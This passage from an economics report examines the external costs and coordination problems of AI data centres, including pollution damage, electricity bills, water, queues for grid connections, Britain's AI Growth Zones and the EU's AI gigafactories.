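The opposite case calls for a charge. When

R + B − D < C < R

the investor will build without help, although society as a whole loses. A Pigouvian tax equal to D makes the investor take the damage into account.

A subsidy equal to the net benefit, which is 2 in the example, would give the investor no reason to reduce the damage. Suppose cleaner power would eliminate the damage at an extra cost of 3. The project would then cost 103 and bring benefits of 105, so it would be worthwhile. With a subsidy of 2, the investor would lose 6 by building it this way. With a subsidy of 10 and a separate charge of 8 for pollution, the investor would choose the cleaner power, avoid the charge and earn 2. Governments should therefore deal with the benefit and the damage separately, even when one project produces both.

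### Pollution from power stations

Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates that electricity for American data centres caused $24.6 billion of damage in 2025. For each facility the calculation is

damage = electricity used × emissions per unit of electricity × damage per ton

Muller, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, assumes that about 2,800 data centres run at 55% of their power capacity. That gives 251 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or 5% to 6% of American electricity generation. Muller assigns each facility the average emission rates of its regional grid. A model called AP4 then estimates how the pollutants form fine particles, where the particles drift and how many early deaths they cause. Muller values each death at $10 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks to their lives, and each ton of carbon dioxide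 at $190, an estimate of its long-term worldwide harm.

Climate damage makes up $20 billion of the total, so the total depends most on the value assigned to carbon. At $50 a ton, it falls to $9.9 billion. It rises to $30.7 billion if particles are deadlier than the central estimate assumes, and to $33.6 billion if data centres run at 75% of capacity. A quarter of the damage comes from 121 cryptocurrency mines. Muller attributes only $3.7 billion to AI, based on an estimate that AI uses 15% of data centres' energy. That share has probably risen a good deal since.

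*Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* argues for replacing average emission rates with marginal rates, which measure how much emissions rise when demand does. Wind farms and nuclear plants usually run as much as they can anyway, so extra demand often means burning more gas or coal. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026) use marginal rates in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*. Their figures for data centres opening between 2024 and 2030 imply roughly half a ton of carbon dioxide and $8 of health damage per megawatt-hour (MWh). With carbon dioxide valued at $190 a ton, the total is about $100 per MWh, close to Muller's estimate of $98. The totals match partly by chance, because the carbon figure is higher than Muller's and the health figure is less than half as large.

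Neither rate quite fits a data centre that will run for decades, because utilities will build new power stations to serve it, and much depends on what kind they build. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) cites a Global Energy Monitor count in which American proposals for gas power tied to data centres nearly doubled in six months.

On Epoch AI's assumptions, a typical one-gigawatt AI campus uses about 7.1 TWh a year. At $98 of damage per MWh, it would do almost $700 million of damage a year. That is more than its $590 million electricity bill and about 8% of its total yearly cost. With carbon valued at $50 a ton, the damage would be about $280 million.

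Muller also estimates that if AI raised American GDP by 0.5%, the damage from AI would equal only 2.4% of the gain. This is a good reason to think AI is worth having, but it does not justify leaving the pollution unpriced, because most of the gain goes to AI companies and their paying customers, while the damage falls on people who have no part in the transaction.

#### Do data centres attract dirtier power?

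*Data, Power and Emissions* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2025) examines about 11,500 American power plants between 2002 and 2022. Plants closer to data centres emitted more carbon dioxide and generated more of their output from non-renewable sources. The paper suggests that data centres need a steady supply of electricity, which wind and solar power cannot easily provide.

The size of the effect is doubtful. In a simple comparison, halving a plant's distance from data centres is associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in the non-renewable share of its output. When Bonfiglioli and colleagues use an instrument based on how close a plant is to areas with data-intensive industries, the estimate rises to 26 points. Wind and solar farms need open land, which is scarce around such areas, so the instrument may partly reflect where they can be built. The study controls for the distance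 to the nearest city and its population, but this may not fully correct the problem. Its non-renewable category also includes nuclear power, which emits almost no carbon, and its data end before the boom in chatbots.

Britain's cleaner grid reduces the damage there. DSIT projects that AI compute in Britain will emit between 34 and 123 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over ten years, or 0.9% to 3.4% of the country's projected emissions. The lower figure depends on the government meeting its plans for clean electricity. At Muller's carbon value, the damage would be roughly $6 billion to $23 billion. Part of this damage is no longer external, because British power stations must buy emissions permits and pass the cost on to data centres through electricity prices. Muller's estimate also does not subtract what American generators pay for permits.

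#### Who breathes the pollution

Data centres tend to be in sparsely populated areas. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues find that planned American sites are in areas about a fifth as densely populated as those without data centres. The host communities are not systematically poorer or less white than others, whereas communities near many other polluting facilities are.

Most of the pollution comes from power stations, which may be far from the data centre, and the wind carries it further. In Muller's estimates, the health damage is greatest in large cities such as Houston, Dallas, Chicago and Pittsburgh. Data centres that generate their own power can also create pollution hotspots. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* describes one that crossed a state border, and cites a Reuters report that pollution from an unpermitted power project of the AI company xAI affects Black communities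 most. Muller's method would miss such a hotspot because it gives every facility the emission rates of its regional grid.

### Higher bills and shifted costs

Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways, and only one of them is an externality.

The first way data centres raise costs for other power customers is through the market price. When demand rises, grid operators have to call on more expensive power stations, and every buyer pays more. This is only a pecuniary effect, which moves money from buyers to the owners of power stations, but the country still loses if those owners are foreign.

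Data centres can also raise other customers' bills through the rules that divide the cost of the grid among its users. Regulators usually let a utility recover the cost of its lines and substations from all its customers. If a data centre needs a new line and pays for only part of it, other customers pay the rest, which is in effect a subsidy that no legislature has voted for. The developer then ignores this external cost when choosing where to build and how much power to request.

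Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year. It has fixed costs of $600 million, and each MWh costs another $40 to produce. If F is the fixed cost, v the variable cost per MWh and Q the quantity sold, the average price it needs is

P = F/Q + v

which comes to $100 per MWh. A data centre then asks for 2 TWh a year.

| Situation | Sales | Average price per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | 10 TWh | $100 |
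| Data centre uses spare capacity | 12 TWh | $90 |
| Data centre needs new equipment costing $180 million a year | 12 TWh | $105 |
| Utility buys the equipment but the data centre never opens | 10 TWh | $118 |

When the utility has spare capacity, adding a data centre lowers everyone's price because more buyers share the same fixed costs. In the third row, the data centre adds $260 million to the utility's costs but pays only $210 million at the average price, so the other customers pay the remaining $50 million. In the last row, they pay for all the unused equipment.

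#### Two studies with opposite results

Alvarez and colleagues find that data centres raised electricity prices in American counties between 1995 and 2020. For 2020, they estimate a price increase of 0.009 when data centre revenue is about 2.7 times as high. This figure appears to be in dollars per kilowatt-hour, which would make the effect about 0.9 cents, or nearly 9% of the 2020 price. The paper describes it as a percentage change, which would make the effect less than 1%, but it also puts the average county's price rise over the period at 0.038. American electricity prices rose by about half, from roughly 7 to 10.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so 0.038 fits a rise in dollars much better than a rise of 3.8%.

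When Alvarez and colleagues compare counties only with others in the same state, the coefficient falls to 0.001 and is no longer statistically significant. Counties that suited data centres may have been in states where prices were rising for other reasons. But a utility often charges the same rates across many counties, so a comparison within one state could miss an increase shared by all the utility's customers. In the revised version, which uses a better instrument, Alvarez and colleagues still find higher prices, but these "emerge later" than the effects on jobs and construction.

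Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, reach the opposite conclusion for 2015 to 2024. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute that the electricity industry funds. The paper compares average household electricity prices between states, holding household demand fixed, and estimates that doubling data centre capacity lowers the price by 3.5%, with an uncertainty range of 1.4% to 12.1%. But its coefficient implies a 3.5% fall when capacity is 2.7 times as high, and a fall of about 2.4% when capacity doubles.

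Watten and colleagues use the length of highway that the federal government planned for each state in 1947 as their instrument. Fibre-optic cables often run along the highways, and data centres tend to be built near the cables. The researchers argue that, after allowing for population and economic output, the plan should affect electricity prices only through data centres.

Because the highway plan never changes, this method can only compare states within the same region. It can't explain why prices in one state rose or fell over time. The study treats California, Texas, Florida and New York as separate single-state regions, so they add nothing to the comparison, although Texas has more data centres than almost any other state. States with long highways also tend to be large, with plenty of room for cheap wind and solar power, which could affect prices independently of data centres. Watten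 and colleagues get a similar answer when they control for new power stations of each type, which removes part of this doubt. Without the instrument, however, the effect within a state is only a tenth as large, and comparing changes from one year to the next gives an effect of zero.

#### Why both could be right

A data centre may raise prices at first and lower them later. When it opens, the grid has to meet the new demand with existing power stations, including the most expensive. Over several years, utilities build new ones and spread the cost of the whole system over more sales. Prices then end up higher only if the new equipment costs more per unit of electricity than the old. In the example above, the utility can spend up to $120 million a year on new equipment before its average price rises.

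The studies cover different periods and prices. Alvarez and colleagues look at the average price for all customers over 25 years. Watten and colleagues look at household prices over ten years in which total electricity demand barely grew, so many utilities probably had spare capacity. Their study also finds that household prices were lower when businesses bought more power. This is evidence against widespread cost-shifting in that period, but it is only a correlation. Bonfiglioli and colleagues mention a third study, from 2025, that found no effect on local prices.

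There is little sign that data centres had raised most households' bills by 2024. In Virginia, where they use more than 20% of the electricity, prices rose about as much as the national average. But conditions have since changed. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers make new capacity more expensive, and that utilities may build for data centres that never open. Either could reverse their result. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that an Ohio utility told households to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of data centres.

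### Water and noise

Data centres use water directly for cooling and indirectly through power stations. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) reports an estimate of 300 billion litres a year for 472 large American sites, about three-quarters of it for generating electricity. The remaining quarter, an average of about 160 million litres a year per site, puts pressure on local supplies. Alvarez and colleagues find that public water systems withdraw more water in counties where data centres grow.

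Yearly totals for water use can hide the main problem, which is peak demand. Data centres need the most cooling water on the hottest days, when households also use more. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that many American communities lack the capacity to supply it on those days. If other customers pay for larger pipes and pumps, that cost is external, like the cost of a subsidised power line. Operators can cool with air instead, but this uses more electricity and so moves some of the burden from the local water system to the grid.

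Noise affects far fewer people. Residents near some data centres describe a constant hum from the cooling fans, and measurements in nearby communities range from 40 to 59 decibels. The World Health Organization recommends no more than 45 decibels of road traffic noise at night. The measurements don't follow the same averaging rules, and researchers have studied only a few sites. Liu's finding that homes near data centres in Virginia and Texas sell for no less than other homes suggests that most neighbours are not badly affected, but large losses for a few houses next to the fans could easily go unnoticed in an average.

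### Charges, tariffs and clean power

A charge on emissions works best at the power station, where it gives utilities a reason to choose cleaner fuel. A tax on the electricity that data centres use can't do this, because it is the same whether the power comes from coal or wind. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first such tax in America.

Charging for the full damage would nearly double the price of electricity in some states. Muller puts the damage in Virginia at $92 per MWh and the commercial price there at $95. But electricity makes up only about 7% of the yearly cost of an AI campus, so doubling its price would raise the total by about 7%, and few AI projects would become unprofitable. The charge would affect where projects get their power more than whether companies build them. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move to places with lower taxes,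 including other countries. Such a move would increase carbon emissions if the new location has a dirtier grid.

Moving data centres to cleaner grids could in principle reduce the damage, which Muller estimates ranges from $66 per MWh in Oregon to $152 in Iowa. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues conclude that policies to influence location would achieve little, because they find that growth in computing accounts for about 97% of the projected rise in pollution between 2024 and 2030, and changes in location for only 3%. However, their calculation measures the effect of the sites developers have already chosen. It doesn't show how much pollution would fall if a charge led developers to choose differently.

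A congestion charge raises the price of electricity where and when the grid is nearly full, which gives data centres a reason to postpone work that can wait. This reduces the need for new lines but can increase emissions. A 2025 study by Christopher Knittel and colleagues, which Bonfiglioli and colleagues summarise, found that flexible data centres cut emissions on grids with plenty of renewable power and raised them on grids that rely on fossil fuels. A government that wants to reduce both congestion and pollution therefore needs a charge for each.

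Special tariffs can stop developers from shifting grid costs to other customers. Ohio makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This protects households if a data centre opens late or never reaches full size. The minimum charge doesn't solve the problem in the third row of the table, where the data centre uses all its power but pays less than the cost of serving it. The tariff also has to charge for the new equipment to solve that problem.

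American politicians broadly agree that data centres should pay for the power infrastructure built to serve them. HEC Paris' *AI data centers amplify grid and energy price risks* reports that in July 2026 the White House expanded a voluntary pledge under which large operators are expected to fund the power stations and grid connections they need. A House committee voted 52–0 the same week for a bill that would only require state regulators to consider ways of making data centres pay.

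Many operators already buy as much renewable electricity over a year as they use, but a data centre can do this by buying surplus solar power at midday and still run on gas at night. CITP's *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* (2026) therefore recommends that governments make subsidies, planning consent and priority for grid connections depend on clean power that matches consumption hour by hour. The power also has to be additional, meaning that it comes from plants that would not otherwise exist. If a data centre buys the output of an old wind farm, the farm's previous customers have to get their power elsewhere. Hourly matching is a reasonable substitute for a carbon price where a government can't impose one. However, it costs operators more than an annual contract, and regulators would have to judge which plants are really new.

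### Bargains with host communities

Neighbours and developers can also settle some of these problems themselves. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if legal rights are clear and bargaining costs little, the people who cause a harm and those who suffer it can agree on an efficient outcome. Lynne Kiesling's *Bargaining with the Data Center* (AEI, 2026) describes community benefits agreements as bargains of this kind. In these agreements, a developer promises a community money, services or limits on nuisance in return for its support.

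Suppose a data centre's noise would do $3 million of harm a year to its neighbours, and the site is worth $10 million a year more to the developer than the next best one. If the neighbours can refuse permission, any annual payment between $3 million and $10 million leaves both sides better off. If quieter fans cost $1 million a year and remove the noise, the developer will offer those instead. If the noise did $12 million of harm a year that nobody could reduce, there would be no deal and the data centre would go elsewhere, as it should. *Communities Should Capture the Benefits of AI Data Centers* (Kreps, 2026) similarly advises local officials to negotiate for better terms before they reject a project.

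Bargaining works for noise because the people affected are few and live nearby, but it can't settle the largest costs. Someone in Chicago who breathes particles from a distant power station takes no part in a rural county's negotiations, and neither do the future victims of climate change. Muller estimates that climate damage alone is about 80% of the total. The same problem arises when a county accepts a data centre whose grid costs fall on customers across the state.

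Local bargains can fail too. A council that wants tax revenue may accept noise on behalf of the few households that have to live with it. But if every household has to consent, one can block a worthwhile project by holding out for a larger share. Neighbours may also agree to a bad deal because they don't know how much water or power the site will need, which is one reason CITP proposes that developers disclose their use as a condition of getting a permit. Once the data centre is running, a community can do little to enforce a vague promise. Sparsely populated areas have fewer people who need to agree, but they are also less likely to have lawyers and engineers who can match the developer's.

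### Costs at home and benefits abroad

The places that power data centres are often not the places that earn the most from them. Muller finds that data centres in North Dakota cause $665 million of damage a year, while the state's data-processing industry contributes only $121 million to GDP. California accounts for 37% of that industry's national output and 2% of the damage. Most of the damage caused in North Dakota is to the climate, so it falls on people all over the world, but the state's residents get little from the industry.

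A country that hosts compute for foreign users faces a similar problem. The table gives rough yearly values for the external effects of a one-gigawatt AI campus. The first two values use Muller's averages for American grids. The others use the illustrative figures for 200 lasting local jobs and a 2% yearly risk of losing access to foreign compute.

| Effect | Value per year | Who gains or loses |
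|---|---|---|
| Climate damage | −$570 million | People worldwide, many not yet born |
| Deaths from air pollution | −$130 million | People downwind |
| Lasting local jobs | +$10 million | The host town |
| Protection against a cut-off | +$40 million to +$200 million | The host country |

The lower security figure is for a foreign operator and the higher one for a domestic operator with its own stored models. If the host country counts only the effects on its own people, and all the air pollution stays within its borders, it loses about $80 million a year with a foreign operator and gains about $80 million with a domestic one. The table leaves out know-how, tax revenue and any grid costs that other customers pay. The pollution costs would be much lower on a cleaner grid than America's.

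Climate damage depends on where a data centre's power comes from, not on where the data centre stands. Refusing a campus that a company then builds abroad prevents climate damage only if the foreign grid is cleaner. If the foreign grid is dirtier, hosting the campus at home reduces climate damage. A country with abundant clean power can therefore claim an external benefit from hosting. The benefit is smaller if the country would otherwise have exported that power to neighbours that burn gas or coal. It also goes mostly to foreigners, so a government that considers only its own citizens has little reason to pay for it.

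If a data centre pays for its pollution, its water and the grid equipment it needs, its exports of computing burden the host's residents no more than exports of cars would. Subsidising a data centre that does not cover these costs makes the host's taxpayers fund a project that also harms them, while most of the profit may go abroad. That risk is high in Britain, where CITP finds that a small number of global companies own or control almost all data centre capacity.

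## Investments that wait for one another

A data centre that would cover all its costs, including the damage it does to others, may still not get built if its profit depends on an investment that someone else hasn't made. A developer won't build where there is no power, and a power company won't build a plant for a customer who may never arrive. It is a coordination failure if both would profit by going ahead together but each waits for the other.

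In the general case described by Juhász and colleagues, a producer's profit depends on how much related activity is undertaken by others, who may be suppliers, customers or makers of products used alongside its own. Coordination failures of this kind usually require economies of scale. If a power company could profitably serve the first few servers from a small generator and expand as more arrived, neither the company nor the servers' owner would have to take a large risk on the other.

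### A power supplier and a data centre

Suppose a power supplier and a data centre developer are each deciding whether to invest 100. Each gets back 130 if the other also invests, but only 60 if the other doesn't.

| | Developer builds | Developer waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier builds** | Both gain 30 | Supplier loses 40, developer gets 0 |
| **Supplier waits** | Supplier gets 0, developer loses 40 | Both get 0 |

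Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning that neither company can do better by changing only its own decision. If both build, a company that pulled out would give up a profit of 30. If both wait, a company that built alone would lose 40. The companies can therefore keep waiting and earn nothing, although both would be better off if both built.

Which outcome they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If *p* is the chance that the other company will invest, building pays when

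130p + 60(1 − p) > 100

This is true when *p* is above four-sevenths, or about 57%. A company that puts *p* at only 50% will wait, which gives the other company a reason to wait too.

A government can break the stalemate by promising the developer 45 if the supplier fails to build. The developer then gets back at least 60 + 45 = 105, a profit of 5, so it builds regardless of what the supplier does. The supplier can see this, expects to get back 130 and builds too, so the government never has to pay. Any guarantee above 40 to either company would work.

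The guarantee is free only if the government has understood the problem correctly. Suppose demand for computing is weaker than the government expected, and each company would get back only 90 even if both invested. The supplier stays out, since it would lose 10 by building. The developer still builds, because the guarantee gives it a profit of 5 when the supplier stays out. The government then pays out 45 on a data centre that cost 100 and brings in 60.

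In a coordination failure, both investments cover their costs once both exist, so no lasting subsidy is necessary. With an externality, the investor would lose money whatever anyone else did, so only a payment can make the investment profitable.

Ordinary delay is different from a coordination failure. If a developer has signed a power contract but must wait three years for the line, a guarantee would not help, because everyone has already committed and the work takes time. A useful test is whether building would start at once if each party knew for certain that the others would invest. If it would, the problem is coordination.

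Companies can often solve such problems without a government. The developer can sign a contract to buy power for fifteen years, which removes the supplier's risk. Or one company can make both investments, spending 200 and getting back 260. Coordination failures are therefore most likely to last where many small parties must agree, or where nobody can make a binding promise. The largest investors in data centres are a few very rich companies with long experience of long-term power contracts.

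### Does power supply wait for data centres?

Electricity is the most plausible case, because power suppliers and data centre developers both have to make large investments that are of little use without the other's. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe several technology companies that arranged the power themselves. Google is building a group of data centres in Minnesota along with 1.9 GW of wind, solar and battery storage. The AI company xAI ran its Colossus site in Tennessee on about 460 MW of gas turbines, and Meta plans 400 MW of its own generation in Ohio. According to the research firm Cleanview, about 30% of planned American data centres expect to use power generated on site.

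Large American projects in Epoch AI's database that generated their own power on site took an average of 13 months to start operating, compared with 25 for those that relied on the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raise these figures to 18 and 30 months for a typical new project, because queues have grown and the database may over-represent unusually fast projects.

On-site power usually costs more than grid electricity and, when it comes from gas, pollutes the surrounding area. It works well for a few hundred megawatts but is hard to run reliably at several gigawatts. Large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. Most operators treat their own generators as a stopgap until the grid connection is ready.

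Smaller developers can't always do this, and a utility may not know which of them to believe. Developers sometimes file speculative requests for power, or request it in several places when they intend to build in one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite people in the industry who say that two-thirds of requests disappear when developers have to pay. If a utility can't tell which requests are real, it should put the chance that any one of them is at about a third. The supplier in the example needs a 57% chance before it will build, so a utility in that position would be right to wait.

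A deposit solves this problem cheaply, because only developers who mean to build will pay it. Ohio's minimum charge for large data centres similarly gives the utility a reason to believe the developer.

Makers of grid equipment may have a more stubborn problem. The average wait for a large transformer in North America has grown from one year before the pandemic to over two years now. Demand for transformers rises and falls, so a manufacturer that builds a factory for the AI boom may be left with idle machines when the boom ends. Many buyers would benefit from the extra capacity, but each needs only a few transformers and has little reason to promise years of orders. A government could promise to buy a minimum number, and would pay little if demand held up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues support such measures only if a lack of investment is holding production back. If the cause is a shortage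 of skilled workers or special steel, a purchase guarantee would mainly raise prices.

#### A three-year lag

If power supply follows data centres after a few years, the evidence points to delay rather than a lasting stalemate. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) compares data centre floor area with newly added generating capacity in 3,005 American counties between 2010 and 2024. When floor area is about 2.7 times as large, a county adds roughly 3 MW more capacity in a year (uncertainty range 1.6 to 4.5 MW). The figure falls to 2 MW when Ma limits the influence of extreme values.

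Ma also follows counties from the year their first data centre appears. The estimate changes little for two years and then jumps in the third, which Ma attributes to the time it takes to build a power station and connect it to the grid. But the range for the third-year estimate runs from a fall of 282 MW to a rise of 3,522 MW, so the jump could be due to chance. The fifth-year estimate is more precise and still positive.

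The central estimate for the third year, 1,620 MW, is also far too large to take literally. The average county adds 9 MW a year, and Ma's main result implies only about 53 MW extra even for the county with the most data centre space in the sample. The timing is more believable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that American power projects connecting in 2024 typically waited 30 months for approval and another 35 months to start operating.

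The pattern also varies by region. New capacity rises with data centre space in the West and falls with it in the Northeast, and there is no clear relationship in the Midwest or South. Ma can't tell whether the result in the Northeast reflects plant closures, imported power or something else. In any case, the nearest suitable site for a power station may be several counties away.

The event study starts when a data centre appears, so it can't identify places where a developer and a power company each waited for the other and neither built. It does suggest that a shortage of local generation need not be permanent where data centres have been built.

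### Local AI firms and specialist suppliers

Supporters of domestic compute sometimes describe a second stalemate, in which AI start-ups don't form because there are no data centres, and nobody builds data centres because there are no start-ups. This can happen only if each needs the other nearby. The World Bank's point that compute is easy to trade across borders suggests that start-ups and data centres usually don't need to be close to each other.

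Prices support this view. In January 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared what Google and Amazon charged for Nvidia's Hopper chips, an older generation, in the countries they studied. Most prices were within a 10% band, though South Korea's were 23% higher. In the two-investor example, a start-up that can rent foreign chips for about the same price might get back 125 instead of 60 without a local data centre, so it would go ahead alone. The data centre could sell to foreign customers and go ahead too, so the outcome in which both wait would no longer be stable.

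Firms that must keep their data in the country are an exception. So are firms that need thousands of chips at once to train a model, since they may not find that many to rent at short notice. But a firm large enough to need that many chips can often arrange the computing itself. Mistral, one of Europe's leading AI developers, for example, invested billions in data centres in Sweden and France in early 2026.

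Specialist suppliers are the third candidate. A country without large data centres may have few contractors who can install liquid cooling, which makes the first data centre more expensive. The American evidence for clusters of suppliers around data centres was weak, however, and contractors can travel. The extra cost is also limited because most of the money goes on computing equipment. If everything else cost 20% more, the total would rise by about 4% to 7%.

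Private companies already bring many of the parties together. *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, from the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, the IFC, describes how colocation developers secure land and power before hyperscale operators lease the space or develop it with them. A single gigawatt campus may also give specialist suppliers enough work. Coordination is harder in a country with only small, scattered projects. A government there might help by publishing a list of planned sites so that suppliers know what is coming.

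### What a year's delay costs

Time to power is the time from approving a data centre project to having its chips running. To compare its importance with that of other costs, Phillips-Robins and colleagues use a model that covers ten countries: the United States and Canada, four in Europe (Britain, France, Germany and Finland), and India, South Korea, Australia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

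The value of about $10 billion for a 100 MW American data centre is the sum of its expected future cash flows, with later ones counting for less. The table shows how much that value falls when one assumption changes.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opening six months late | $353 million |
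| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |
| No immediate tax deduction for equipment | $61 million |

In the model, a hyperscale operator pays from its own cash and fills the building with Nvidia's GB200 chips. It rents the chips out or uses them itself, at an initial rate of $10 an hour, and they are in use 70% of the time. Rental prices fall as newer chips appear, and the operator replaces its chips every four years. After twelve years, the model adds a final value equal to eight times average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Each result is the average of two cases, one in which the operator waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts with its own gas generators.

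Most of the cost of delay comes from discounting. The model reduces the value of future money by about 6% a year after inflation. If a delay simply moved every payment and receipt back by a year, a project worth V would lose

V × (1 − 1/1.06)

or 5.7% of its value. For a $10 billion project that is $566 million, very close to the model's $543 million.

The cost of delay therefore depends on how profitable the project is. A data centre worth $1 billion would lose about $57 million by opening a year late, but a doubling of electricity prices would cost it hundreds of millions. The two losses are equal when the project is worth about $8 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that 5% more revenue raises a project's value by about 8.5%. If a fall in revenue lowers the value in the same proportion, doubled electricity prices would cost more than a year's delay once revenue was about 12% below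 their assumption. They also note that power costs matter more as profits shrink.

#### How the countries compare

A data centre is worth the most in the UAE, 3.5% more than in the United States, which ranks second. Finland and Canada come next, India is fifth and Germany is last. The order largely follows the estimated time to power, which is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A year's delay would move the United States down to fifth, and building a year faster would move India up to second.

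*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also compares a 100 MW data centre in the UAE with one in the United States and finds similar total costs. This supports the view that the UAE has little cost advantage. The comparison doesn't include differences in the time needed to connect to the grid, so it can't confirm the UAE's advantage in speed.

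The UAE's lead also depends on peace. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres there. If war delayed construction by six months and raised building and insurance costs, the model would put a data centre in the UAE 1.7% below one in the United States. A longer war that delayed construction by a year would put it 7.8% below, in sixth place.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate to high confidence in their American timelines, but only moderate to low confidence in the others. They relied mainly on two projects by one company for the Indian grid. They also assume the same revenue in every country, which may understate the value of building in South Korea. Because the model counts money in whole years, a short extra delay can push the purchase of chips into the next year and make the project look more valuable. As a result, a one-year delay costs less in the model than two six-month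 delays.

The country figures also leave out most of the time that developers spend on planning permission, because they measure time from when a project has its main permits and has settled how it will get power. They do include the wait for a grid connection, so the model provides better evidence for reforming the grid than for reforming planning, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend both.

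The $543 million is also a loss to the developer rather than to the host country. If customers can use another data centre in the meantime, most of them lose little. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing the delay should count the taxes and other local benefits that would arrive a year late, which are far smaller.

### Slow permits and connection queues

Phillips-Robins and colleagues report waits for a grid connection of up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and Northern Virginia, five to seven in Britain, and under three in Italy. These waits can be longer than the model's time to power because the model also includes projects that start with their own generators.

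When developers are willing to pay for power and can't get it, the rules of the connection queue are often to blame. A normal seller that runs short raises its price, and buyers with less urgent needs drop out. Many grid operators instead give out connections in order of application and charge little for holding a place. Developers then apply early and file many applications, so serious projects wait behind speculative ones. Economists call this a government failure rather than a market failure, because public rules prevent a possible gain.

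Market failures help explain why governments regulate grids and require permits. Two competing sets of power lines would be wasteful, and data centres can harm their neighbours. Part of the resulting wait is useful. In January 2025, Texas took less than two weeks to approve ten gas turbines for OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene. The speed helped the developer, but a longer review might have found ways to reduce the pollution. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that faster reviews can miss environmental risks and that faster connections can strain old equipment.

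The distinction affects which remedy would work. If a region's grid can connect five data centres a year and ten developers are waiting, a subsidy might raise the number waiting to fifteen, but the region would still get only five data centres a year. Taxpayers would also be paying developers who had wanted to build anyway. A guarantee wouldn't help either, because the developers already want the power.

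Changing the rules can help without much public money. Utilities can charge fees that rise as a project advances, remove projects that miss their deadlines, or let developers sell their places in the queue to others who value them more. Data centres can also agree to use less grid power at busy times. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that reducing demand 1% of the time would make room for 110 GW of new data centres in the United States and the European Union.

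Grids can connect power stations sooner too. Texas lets them start before it has finished strengthening the wider network, and limits their output when lines are full. It connects projects in two to three years, while five to seven is typical elsewhere in the United States. Britain introduced a similar policy in 2010 and cut average waits by five years. Unlike Texas, Britain pays power stations when it tells them to reduce output, which costs customers at least £1 billion a year.

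The UAE avoids much of the queue because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. Coordination by command works quickly when officials choose well, but it can make supply less reliable for other customers. A country with independent regulators and private landowners can't easily copy this approach.

### Britain's AI Growth Zones

Britain is trying to solve the grid and planning problems in selected places. The UK government's plan, *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), identifies slow grid connections as the biggest obstacle. It promises to cut the wait for power by up to five years and attract up to £100 billion of extra investment.

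The government plans to remove speculative projects from the grid connection queue and give the freed capacity to AI Growth Zones and other projects it considers strategic. It would also reserve capacity for a zone at a particular connection point. It may let developers build their own high-voltage lines and substations where that is quicker. It is also setting up a £4.5 million national team of experts to help local councils with planning, and ministers may take over some planning decisions.

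A delivery unit gives investors a single point of contact. Each zone also gets a taskforce of developers, utilities and officials. Bringing these parties together is the simplest remedy for a coordination failure, and it costs little even if it fails.

Reserving grid capacity is riskier. It reassures a developer that power will be available, much as a guarantee does, but if no developer comes, the capacity sits unused while a factory or housing estate waits for it. Moving a zone up the queue also moves somebody else down, unless the capacity comes from projects that would never have been built. Removing speculative projects is therefore the most valuable part of the plan, and would help even if the government gave no priority to AI.

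Data centres in some zones will also get cheaper electricity from April 2027, if the necessary legislation passes in time. The discount is up to £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. Scotland sometimes has more wind power than the grid can carry south, and paying wind farms to switch off is expensive. A data centre in Scotland can use some of that surplus, which saves other customers money. A discount equal to that saving would pay for an external benefit rather than coordinate investments. The discount should depend on when the data centre uses power, because there is no surplus on a still day.

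The government expects the discount to save a 500 MW data centre up to £80 million a year, or £16 million for each 100 MW. Over twelve years, at the 6% discount rate in the Carnegie model, the saving for each 100 MW is worth roughly $180 million before tax. Opening an American data centre three months earlier is worth almost the same in that model. If the zones do shorten the wait by years, developers will value the speed much more than the discount.

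In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues thought it was still uncertain whether the zones would deliver the faster connections that developers hope for. The plan commits to exploring several of its most important measures, including self-built power lines, but not to introducing them by a fixed date.

### Europe's AI gigafactories

The European Union is using a promise of future customers instead. The EU uses the term "AI gigafactory" for a very large AI data centre that private companies build and run with public support. Each must have three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful existing "AI factories", the EU's smaller public computing centres.

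The European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, none of them binding. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene received its first Nvidia chips that same month. By December it was running about 100,000 Nvidia chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for bids.

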